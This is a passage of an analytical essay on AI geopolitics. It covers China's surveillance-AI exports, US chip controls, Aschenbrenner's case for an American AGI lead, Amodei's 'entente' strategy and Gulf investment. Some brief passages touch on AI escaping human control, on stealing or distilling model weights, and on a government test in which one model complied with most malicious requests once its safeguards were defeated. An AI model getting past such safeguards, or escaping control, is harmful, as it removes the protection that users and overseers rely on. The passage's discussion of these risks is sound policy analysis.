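If China's surveillance technology stayed in China, it would matter mostly to people there. Much of the alarm in Washington was about exports. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, and the United States was close behind with 215. Their averages for the 100 largest economies show who bought from whom:

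| Importing country | Deals with China | Deals with the US | Deals with all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies, partly because they are richer. After adjusting for wealth and distance, the two groups were about equally likely to buy it from a given exporter, even though autocracies and weak democracies bought less of other advanced technology, such as robots and genomics equipment. Relative to the pattern in its other high-tech exports, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American sales did not favour autocracies and weak democracies in this way, even before Microsoft, IBM and Google restricted theirs.

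The timing of purchases suggests that some buyers wanted surveillance AI to control unrest. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import the technology from China, though the 7-point estimate is statistically weak. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in mature democracies, in purchases from the United States, or in imports of other Chinese technology.

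In autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, elections tended to become less free and fair afterwards. Only 1 of the 21 heaviest buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. The economists themselves cautioned that the cameras need not have caused the decline, since a ruler who is cracking down will probably buy cameras and rig elections at the same time. Elections also got worse in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although this estimate is less certain. The economists also had to rely on deals that companies or the press had made public, and knew the price of only about 5% of them.

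Carter and Carter came closer to measuring cause and effect. They studied 153 projects by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. They estimated what would have happened in each recipient country without the technology, using data from countries that had not received it. In autocracies, the technology led to more digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online filtering, and arrests or other punishment for online posts. They found none of these effects in democracies. They think courts, legislatures, the press and civil society stopped democratic governments from misusing equipment that also has ordinary uses.

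They disagree with Beraja and colleagues about who gets the technology. In their data, Huawei projects went to countries with large markets, a need for cheap telecoms and a history of Chinese aid, and regime type made no difference. But most of what Huawei builds is ordinary telecoms infrastructure, which any poor country might want, whereas Beraja and colleagues counted sales of surveillance AI by many companies.

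Both studies suggest that the effects of Chinese surveillance technology depend heavily on the buyer's political institutions. The technology made some autocracies more repressive, but neither study gives evidence that it turned established democracies into dictatorships. This supports a modest version of the fear about exports, that a strong Chinese AI industry helps existing autocrats stay in power. This difference between buyers also gives some support to premise 4, that regime type shapes how a state uses AI.

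### When the data is wrong

Harari attributed the weakness of twentieth-century dictatorships to a shortage of processing power. Those dictatorships also had trouble getting honest information, because subjects hid their opinions and officials hid their failures. In the 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could make this second problem worse. Democratic leaders learn about their mistakes from elections, protests and critical journalism. An autocrat who has suppressed these may hope that machine learning can replace them by inferring what people want from how they behave. But the system learns from records that fear and censorship have distorted. If the ruler acts on its output, those actions shape the next records, and the error can grow.

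Suppose, for example, that police arrest many members of an ethnic minority because their superiors consider it disloyal. An algorithm trained on the arrests will identify more suspects in the same group, and arresting them will produce data that seems to confirm the original suspicion. Democracies can make this mistake too, but a newspaper or a court may expose it. Farrell and his co-authors thought AI threatened democracies in a different way, by feeding polarisation and distrust. They did not find the autocrats' problem reassuring, because a deluded ruler with a powerful army can be more dangerous than a well-informed one.

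This is consistent with the findings on protest, because a camera can identify demonstrators without showing why they are demonstrating. Beraja and colleagues found less unrest, but people may have been just as angry. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* raises the possibility that tools of control cause some of the discontent they are meant to suppress. AI could therefore make an autocracy both harder to overthrow and worse at governing.

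Much more capable AI might change this, perhaps by detecting when officials were lying or inferring what people really thought from subtler clues. But the ruler would have to want unwelcome answers, and the engineers would have to be willing to build a system that gave them. An autocracy that misreads its own data might be slower to build transformative AI, but might also use it worse if it succeeded.

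### A club of democracies

In late 2020, *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Cohen and Fontaine, 2020) proposed that twelve leading democracies, a "T-12", work together on technology in response to China's progress. Jared Cohen was a Google executive and former State Department official, and Richard Fontaine ran the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Fontaine told the journalist Ryan Heath, in *Russia is winning the Arctic long game* (2020), that China had moved ahead of the United States in facial and voice recognition, 5G, digital payments, quantum communications and commercial drones. He thought probably only a club of democracies could now contain or outpace China.

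Technical standards, the shared specifications that let equipment from different companies work together, were a large part of what US policymakers thought was at stake. A country whose companies write the standards can collect licence fees and influence what the equipment does, including how easily governments can use it to watch people. Policymakers could care about this without expecting AGI. A country that lost influence over one generation of standards could also compete for the next.

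Proposals differed from the start on which countries should be members. Cohen and Fontaine's twelve members included India and Israel. A CNAS (2020) report from about the same time left both out. It proposed a technology alliance of the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

A small club also leaves out the countries where Chinese and Western companies compete most directly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise* makes this objection, citing "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil that would have no seat. It also warns that such a group could take on too many issues to achieve much on any of them. Carter and Carter's results strengthen the first objection. If countries choose Huawei because it is cheap, a club of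 rich democracies would have to help them afford an alternative, because agreeing on values among its own members will not win them over.

### The commission and the contest of values

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence brought these concerns together. Congress had created it in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it as the world's AI leader within a decade. They described the competition as one of values as well as power, and pointed to China's use of AI on its own citizens as a warning to anyone who cared about liberty.

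The commissioners recommended much more public spending on research, a coalition of democracies to coordinate technology policy, and a military ready to use AI by 2025. They also wanted to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, partly by working with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they doubted that anyone could verify it or that Russia and China would comply.

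The commissioners did take some risks from AI itself seriously. They wanted better testing of military systems, talks with Russia and China about accidental escalation, and a commitment from all three countries that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. These were sensible precautions against AI that malfunctions or acts too fast for people to intervene. But the commissioners were mainly planning for the systems of the coming decade, and did not build their strategy around AI that might escape human control altogether. Some researchers had warned in 2018 that talk of a race could itself be dangerous, but the commissioners thought the competition was already under way.

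Schmidt made the political argument more bluntly in an essay for Project Syndicate later in 2021. He called China a "peer technological competitor" that wanted to reshape the global order, and said AI underpinned a "contest of values between democracy and authoritarianism". He argued that AI would determine which countries set the rules for the coming century, a version of premise 4. But setting rules for other countries, even for a century, is a much weaker kind of power than being able to overpower them. Schmidt was asking democracies to prove that they could succeed in an era of technological change, rather than to win before their chance was permanently lost.

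### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips. It also limited the help Americans could give Chinese chipmakers. Officials gave military reasons, including nuclear weapons research, autonomous systems and faster military planning. They also cited human rights, specifically China's use of advanced computing for surveillance and repression (The New York Times, *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*).

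The controls suited their military aims better than their aim of curbing repression. Training a large AI model or simulating a nuclear explosion takes thousands of advanced chips, but police can run facial recognition on much less powerful hardware, and China already had hundreds of millions of cameras. The rules also did little to limit Chinese exports of surveillance equipment, the part of "digital authoritarianism" that had most alarmed American officials. They were much better suited to slowing China's development of the large general-purpose models that became the centre of the debate after OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later.

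The US aim had also become more ambitious. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. This goal has no natural stopping point, and a government can pursue it without deciding what the lead is for.

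People who later argued for an American lead in AGI could therefore draw on much existing policy. The US government already divided the world's AI powers into democracies and autocracies, had several designs for a coalition, and was using export controls to hold China back. They had to add the idea of a decisive and irreversible win. Officials between 2017 and 2022 feared a stronger Chinese army, Chinese standards and better-equipped dictators, which were serious threats but not permanent ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing teams, an enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. The officials' fears justify an enmity well below 1, because a world that ran on Chinese technology would still be far better than a disaster that killed everyone. Such fears could justify spending billions on chips, but not accepting a substantial risk of extinction to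 stay ahead.

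## The 2024 case for an American lead

The idea of a decisive and irreversible win reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that spring. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. Kannegieter (2024) pointed out in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same predictions. One of the essays, "The Free World Must Prevail", contains nearly all of the regime claim.

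### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner began with premises 1 and 2, that AI will bring immense power and that a lead can become lasting dominance. He agreed that a country that falls behind in one weapon, such as stealth aircraft, can usually make up for it elsewhere. He thought superintelligence was different because it would speed up work on every weapon at once. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

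He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap could mean. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
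| Deaths | 292 | 20,000–50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | over 3,000 |

Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological lead that won the Gulf War. The arithmetic roughly works for the longer leads. If a century of progress took ten years, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. A one-year lead would be worth 20 years only if progress were twice as fast. At the original speed, a two-month lead would be worth less than two years, too little to have won that war.

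All of this assumes that the leader can quickly turn designs into weapons. Aschenbrenner expected robots to automate factories too, which would let the leader build billions of drones while its economy grew by tens of per cent a year. He admitted that unknown obstacles could slow this down. If building the factories took years, a follower would have more time to catch up in AI.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably overcome these as well. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He concluded that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance".

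This is much harder than beating the Iraqi army. In one of Aschenbrenner's own examples, defences stopped "99%" of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack on Israel. If the missiles had been nuclear, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities. The leading country would also have to trust new systems to work perfectly the first time. Aschenbrenner listed ways superintelligence might do this, but he had no evidence that any of them would be reliable enough. He acknowledged in a footnote that a country about to fall behind permanently would have a strong incentive to disable its rival's data centres first. Coming close to a decisive advantage could therefore start a war.

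He was less sure that a lead of only a few months would be enough to win, calling it "plausible" if AI improved itself very rapidly. In that time, one side might go from roughly human-level AI to something far better. It might then win before it had built many weapons, by shutting down enemy forces through hacking, threatening enemy leaders with small drone swarms, or developing new bioweapons. This version of the argument matters most in a close race, but it has the weakest historical evidence, and the Gulf War doesn't support it. It depends on how fast AI can improve itself and on whether hacking can disable a modern military.

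### How China could catch up

Premise 6 requires that trying to win can change who wins. In 2024 many people thought the United States was safely ahead because it had the best laboratories and had restricted China's access to chips. Aschenbrenner agreed that Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American companies. But he expected China to make an enormous effort once the CCP understood what AGI could do, and he thought it could succeed by building more than the United States and stealing American methods.

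China could already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the one used for Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. Aschenbrenner estimated that Huawei's version gave a third to a half as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best chip. He thought China could afford this, because AI chips make up only 50–60% of the cost of a data centre, and manufacturing the processor costs less than 5% of what Nvidia charges for it. The bigger uncertainty for him was how many such chips China could produce.

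China had the advantage in electricity. He expected the largest computing cluster of around 2030 to need about 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had added generating capacity roughly equal to the United States' total, while American capacity had barely grown.

American companies had better algorithms, and Aschenbrenner thought these might soon be worth as much as 10 or even 100 times more computing power. But he considered the companies' security so poor that China could easily steal their methods. It could also steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which are all anyone needs to run a copy. With the weights of an AI that could do AI research, China could start its own rapid cycle of improvement and, if it took fewer precautions, finish first. Some people objected that stolen methods are useless without hands-on experience. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese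 engineers already had this experience from training their own large models, and that someone could explain the remaining secrets in a one-hour call.

If he was right about theft, building AI faster would not by itself give the United States much of a lead, since China could take whatever American companies built. He therefore called most urgently for better security, predicting that without it, key breakthroughs would leak to the CCP within 12 to 24 months. Someone who opposes racing could also support better security, because guarding a model does not require developing the next one more recklessly.

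### Democracy as error correction

Aschenbrenner addressed premises 4 and 5, about how a regime would use its power and whether anyone could reverse the result, by describing a dictator with superintelligence. Millions of robots would police the population, AI systems would assess every citizen for dissent using nearly perfect lie detection, and a robotic army would never stage a coup. He thought this would remove almost every historical threat to a dictator's rule, as Finnveden and colleagues had argued in more detail. The dictator could also use superintelligence to conquer other countries.

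Aschenbrenner's evidence about China was the CCP's record, including mass surveillance, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. This record is good evidence that the party would use AI to control people it already rules or claims to rule, but weaker evidence that it would try to rule everybody else. Aschenbrenner said he did not know the party's intentions and that it might leave other countries alone, but he was unwilling to take the chance.

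Aschenbrenner wrote that he believed in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and said that whether Americans had better values was not his only concern. People have often been certain of moral beliefs that their descendants rejected, so he put his faith in error correction, experimentation, competition and adaptation. Many early democracies denied women the vote, for example, but women could organise, argue and eventually change the law. A permanent dictatorship could make its founder's mistakes permanent, even if the founder had better values than most people.

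This argument could persuade someone who thinks Chinese and American values are equally good. It depends on the winner leaving the future open, not on voters being wise or any particular American government being admirable. A democracy that used superintelligence to impose its present values for ever would make the mistake Aschenbrenner feared. He wrote that anyone with this power would find it hard to resist crushing opposition and imposing a grand plan. He hoped Americans would instead follow their constitution's founders and let very different values flourish.

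Aschenbrenner's plan for an American victory fits awkwardly with his reason for wanting one. Competition between countries is one way to discover mistakes, and a state that could overpower all the others could end that competition. Bostrom raised the same problem about a singleton. People outside the United States also couldn't vote out its government. Aschenbrenner's solution was for the United States to promise not to interfere in other countries, which would preserve some variety if it kept the promise.

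Error correction is also a reason to worry about extinction, since nobody would be left to correct the mistake that caused it. Anyone who values democracy for its ability to correct errors, as Aschenbrenner does, should be especially reluctant to accept a substantial risk of losing control of AI in order to win.

### A lead as a safety measure

Aschenbrenner did worry about losing control of AI, and he thought this was another reason for America to be far ahead. Like Drexler, he wanted a lead that left time for caution, especially while AI was rapidly improving itself. During that period, developers might need to stop for six months to make sure they could trust their systems, or move much of their computing power from improving AI to making it safe.

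After such a pause, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would be four months behind. Aschenbrenner expected that with only two months, the United States would "almost certainly race" without stopping, out of fear of what China would do. He used this argument to support the second part of premise 6, that the downsides of trying to win are acceptable. If a larger lead makes AI safer, seeking one could reduce the danger that opponents of racing care about most.

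Whether a lead makes AI development safer depends on how a country gets it. Better security and export controls hold back the follower. Skipping safety tests also increases the lead, but it takes the risk the lead was supposed to prevent. The leader also has to be willing to use the extra time for safety. A company two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, so it may not dare to pause. Aschenbrenner saw this problem and said American companies would have to coordinate before they could "spend some of our lead".

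In Armstrong and colleagues' model, doubling the lead adds no safety if the teams also come to fear a rival's victory twice as much.

Aschenbrenner dismissed the obvious alternative, a treaty in which the United States and China both slowed down, as "fanciful". He reasoned that any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign would also understand that a lead of a few months could bring permanent dominance. Each would be tempted to cheat and would fear that the other was already cheating.

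He compared this with nuclear arms control. After the agreements of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had given up all their warheads, the first to rebuild a few could have threatened the other. He thought an agreement to limit AI would be unstable in the same way as total nuclear disarmament.

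This objection depends on his most tentative military claim, that a few months could be enough for dominance. If dominance took years, each country would have time to discover cheating and respond. A data centre using many gigawatts would also be hard to hide, although better algorithms might let a cheating country use a smaller one.

Aschenbrenner wanted a deal with China, but only after it was clear that the United States would win. The Americans would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology. But by then China would have no way to enforce the American promise. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have good reason to steal the technology or sabotage the American effort while they still could.

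### Who would control the winning AI

Premise 3, that the winner controls its AI, gets less support. Aschenbrenner considered alignment a serious technical problem but expected researchers to solve it. Dubach (2026) notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's political conclusions depend on this optimism, because if researchers failed, a government project would give the state a weapon it could not control.

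The premise also requires the people operating the AI to answer to the state. In *IV. The Project*, the next essay in the series, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a prediction, but he also thought it was necessary because private companies could not keep out Chinese spies and a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

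He trusted American institutions more because courts, laws, and generals who refuse illegal orders had restrained the government for over 200 years. But by his own account of dictatorship, these restraints might stop working, because a robotic army would have no generals to refuse orders. He suggested Senate confirmation for the project's most important officials and admitted that hardly anyone had worked out what the other checks should be. Premise 4 is therefore partly an assumption, because it depends on the winning democracy remaining a democracy.

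The argument is urgent because it expects AGI soon. Kannegieter argued in August 2024 that AGI by 2027 was unlikely because language models could not reason and nobody knew how to stop them inventing facts. His claim about reasoning now looks wrong. But he also warned that leaders who expect a decisive contest within a few years "could potentially rationalize almost anything" to win it, and that warning doesn't depend on whether models can reason.

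### Altman's democratic vision

In July 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a shorter and milder argument in *The Washington Post*. He said the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread its benefits, and AI led by authoritarian governments, which would use it to strengthen their own power. "There is no third option," he wrote, but this leaves out several possibilities, including a world where both sides have advanced AI and one where nobody controls it.

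Altman compared AI to electricity and the internet, and his article has no equivalent of the Gulf War. He warned that authoritarian governments in the lead would spy on their citizens, develop better cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data. Those are serious harms, but other countries could resist or later reverse them, so his argument relies on much weaker versions of premises 2 and 5.

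Altman called for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions to set safety norms. Aschenbrenner would have agreed with the first two. But Altman also wanted to keep talking with China, and suggested that an AI body might resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wanted American open-source models to be easy for developers abroad to get, whereas Aschenbrenner thought open-sourcing the most advanced models would hand them to the CCP.

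Aschenbrenner and Altman disagreed most about companies like OpenAI. Aschenbrenner thought it would be insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence. Altman wanted the government to work with private companies and help them build, and he credited America's lead to a political system that had empowered them. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described the "general undertone" of Altman's article as being that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Altman could be right about China even though OpenAI stood to gain, but his interests may help explain why he called for public support without public control.

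### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, asked Congress for something closer to Aschenbrenner's project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members approved the report. They also wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of lower-priority ones.

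The commissioners gave little argument for any of this. They defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. Their summary of the evidence covers chips, cloud computing, models and data, but contains no argument that AGI is near or that getting it first would be decisive. They wrote more generally that a lead in technologies with first-mover advantages would "tip the balance of power". They also found that the United States was already ahead in AI models and total computing power.

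Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States would be able to slow down. The commission's recommendation includes no safety research and no plan for using the lead, and it does not depend on any belief about democracy.

### The forecasts by late 2026

The US government has not yet done what Aschenbrenner expected, although his deadline of 2027 or 2028 has not passed. Dubach found that by May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. The nearest thing was the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which President Trump described in the language of the Manhattan Project, but which mobilised the national laboratories for scientific research with AI.

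The government has shown more interest in owning part of the industry. In June 2026, Trump said he was open to a "partnership" with AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading companies give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A 5% stake would not let the government control a company, let alone run it as a defence project. The government had still not taken over the AI companies by late October, when *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argued that it should.

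American policy towards foreign buyers also moved away from Aschenbrenner's advice to keep American computing clusters out of dictatorships. Dubach records that the Trump administration approved 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The administration also relaxed some controls on China, and in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China a powerful older chip, the H200, if the US government got 25% of the revenue. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the belief that a few months' lead could decide the world's future.

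Aschenbrenner was right that China could compete. Its progress has come from many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong ones against three American leaders. Aschenbrenner seems to have been less accurate about how China would catch up. Dubach argues that companies such as DeepSeek did so through published research, reverse engineering and efficient training, without stealing weights. Chinese developers also used distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones, which securing the weights does not prevent. Successful espionage may stay secret, though, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can rule out that important methods leaked.

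Estimates of the American lead vary with the measure. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, September 2026) reported that Western experts generally put it at around six months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) put the difference in performance at only about 3%. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, late November 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

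A change in one set of tests shows how uncertain these comparisons are. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026) reported in December that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 47 against 65 for the leading American model. It had ranked fourth before the testers added harder scientific and software tasks in October. Qi thought the new tests better measured what matters. If so, the older ones had made China look closer than it was.

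A lead of six to nine months is much longer than the two months that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no room for caution, and much shorter than the two years he wanted. The six-month pause he imagined would use up most or all of a lead that short.

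## Proposals for a coalition of democracies, 2024–2026

Aschenbrenner's plan centred on a project run by the US government. Four months later, in October 2024, Dario Amodei published a plan centred on a coalition of democracies. *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what AI could do for medicine and poverty, but Amodei doubted that AI would favour democracy without deliberate effort, since autocrats could use it to improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrived.

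### The entente strategy

Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up its own systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, giving it a clear lead, though perhaps only a temporary one. It would use this lead to gain military superiority and to offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated. Amodei hoped they would eventually prefer to stop competing with democracies and accept the same bargain, rather than fight "a superior foe".

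Unlike Aschenbrenner's argument, this plan doesn't require AI powerful enough for the coalition to disarm a nuclear power within months, but it depends more on diplomacy. It fails if adversaries care more about independence than about medicine and growth, or if other countries can get similar AI elsewhere.

Amodei also gave autocrats a reason to refuse the bargain, because the democracies offering it would be helping their opponents to remove them. He hoped that democracies with better AI could offer people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments couldn't block, and he imagined dissidents with an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this threat would raise enmity even as the shared benefits lowered it.

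In a footnote, Amodei credited the name "entente" to the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and said the paper laid out roughly the same strategy. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, also linked the term to Amodei and RAND, and criticised the strategy as contrary to American security interests. That December, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, urged the United States to work with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Their co-authors included Jason Matheny, RAND's president, and Eric Schmidt. The entente is similar to the technology clubs that people in these circles had proposed in 2020, but its proponents had far more powerful AI in mind.

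### Atoms for Peace and an "eternal 1991"

Amodei compared the carrot in his proposal to Atoms for Peace, the program President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953 to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology. Eisenhower's speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Cullen O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, had already developed the comparison in more detail in *Chips for Peace* (July 2024). He proposed that states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together keep chips from states that refuse to do the same. The benefits would compensate members for the cost of the rules, and the export controls would stop outsiders from undercutting them. O'Keefe thought the United States and its democratic allies could enforce this because they contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

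Eisenhower's bargain was narrower than Amodei's. He asked countries to use nuclear technology peacefully, whatever their form of government, and the Soviet Union was a founding member of the IAEA. O'Keefe stayed closer to this precedent. He made safety rules a condition of entry and left open whether only democracies could join.

Countries that shared nuclear technology also sometimes lost control of how it was used or who held it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967, and a revolution brought a hostile government to power 12 years later. O'Keefe warned that a member of an AI agreement could similarly leave and keep the chips or the model weights. He also acknowledged that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that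 some people in poorer countries felt nuclear benefit-sharing had fallen short of its promises.

Amodei thought a successful entente could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He knew that this advantage had not lasted the first time. American policymakers had expected trade to liberalise China, and it hadn't. But he thought AI might let democracies turn a temporary advantage into a durable one, which is premise 5 of the regime claim with the democracies as winners.

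A coalition of several governments is less dangerous than a single state that rules everyone, because its members can restrain one another. But they would also have to remain democracies. Amodei later proposed limits on democracies' own use of AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises these limits as avoiding uses that would make democracies more like their adversaries.

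### Two scenarios for 2028

By May 2026, Amodei's company, Anthropic, was asking for specific policies. It expected transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, and its *2028* paper described two possible versions of that year.

In the first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. When an American company releases a much better model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI. American AI also supports most of the world economy, which makes the coalition more attractive to join. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster than its rivals, its hackers get deeper into other countries' infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI across much of the developing world.

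Anthropic thought computing power would decide between these futures. It cited an analysis in which the chips Huawei produces have 4% of the total processing performance of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cited an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if America tightened its controls. Unlike the comparison of the two companies' output, this estimate counts the computing power each country's developers could use, wherever the chips came from.

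Anthropic did not explain how it converted a gap in computing power into months. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a developer with one-eleventh of its rival's computing power would be roughly 18 to 21 months behind, which is within Anthropic's range.

The trouble with this conversion is that Chinese developers already had far less computing power and were only several months behind. Anthropic's explanation was that they had found ways around the controls:

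- **Smuggling.** US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Foreign data centres.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. US law restricted the sale of chips but not their use from a distance. The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January 2026 to change this, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.
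- **Distillation.** Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

If these methods explain most of China's progress, stopping them could create the gap that Anthropic wanted. If Chinese developers have kept up mainly through published research and efficient training, as Dubach argues, the gain would be smaller. Nobody outside the companies can measure very well how much each contributed. Anthropic also sells the models that its rivals are distilling, so it would benefit from a crackdown even if the American lead didn't grow.

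Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic thought a large lead would make development safer, and it added that Chinese developers were less careful. In a US government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The difference in protection against misuse is large, but the test didn't measure who would be better at keeping control of a much more capable system.

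The 2024 entente proposal envisaged a point at which adversaries would stop competing, but Anthropic now expected an open-ended contest. Of the four fronts it named, it considered model quality the most important, but thought China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) had already compared the competition to a marathon to spread AI through the economy and criticised officials for preparing for a sprint to AGI.

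In a marathon of that sort, getting the best model a few months early matters much less, and so does the regime claim. Anthropic still called 2026 a "breakaway opportunity" because it expected AI to speed up AI research. If it does, there could be a point after which the follower can't catch up, which in practice would be much like a finish line.

### Gulf money and electricity

Frontier AI needs a great deal of money and electricity, and the Gulf monarchies have both. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts. G42, a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, would build it, and American companies would operate data centres there. OpenAI and its partners planned a one-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE. Humain, an AI company owned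 by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, agreed to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. In return, the company asked them to invest in its infrastructure. OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI". Its first partner was the UAE, whose people cannot vote out their rulers. OpenAI seems to have used "democratic" to describe itself and its products more than the government buying them.

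In a July 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment, although this would probably enrich dictators. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Two months later, the Qatar Investment Authority took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round.

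Amodei defended the decision by arguing that taking money is different from handing over part of the AI supply chain. He still worried about very large data centres in autocracies, but was willing to accept investors who got no control over the company. The distinction is reasonable, because the government of the country where a data centre stands can cut off its electricity or send soldiers into it, which a minority shareholder can't do. But Amodei conceded that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf governments some influence.

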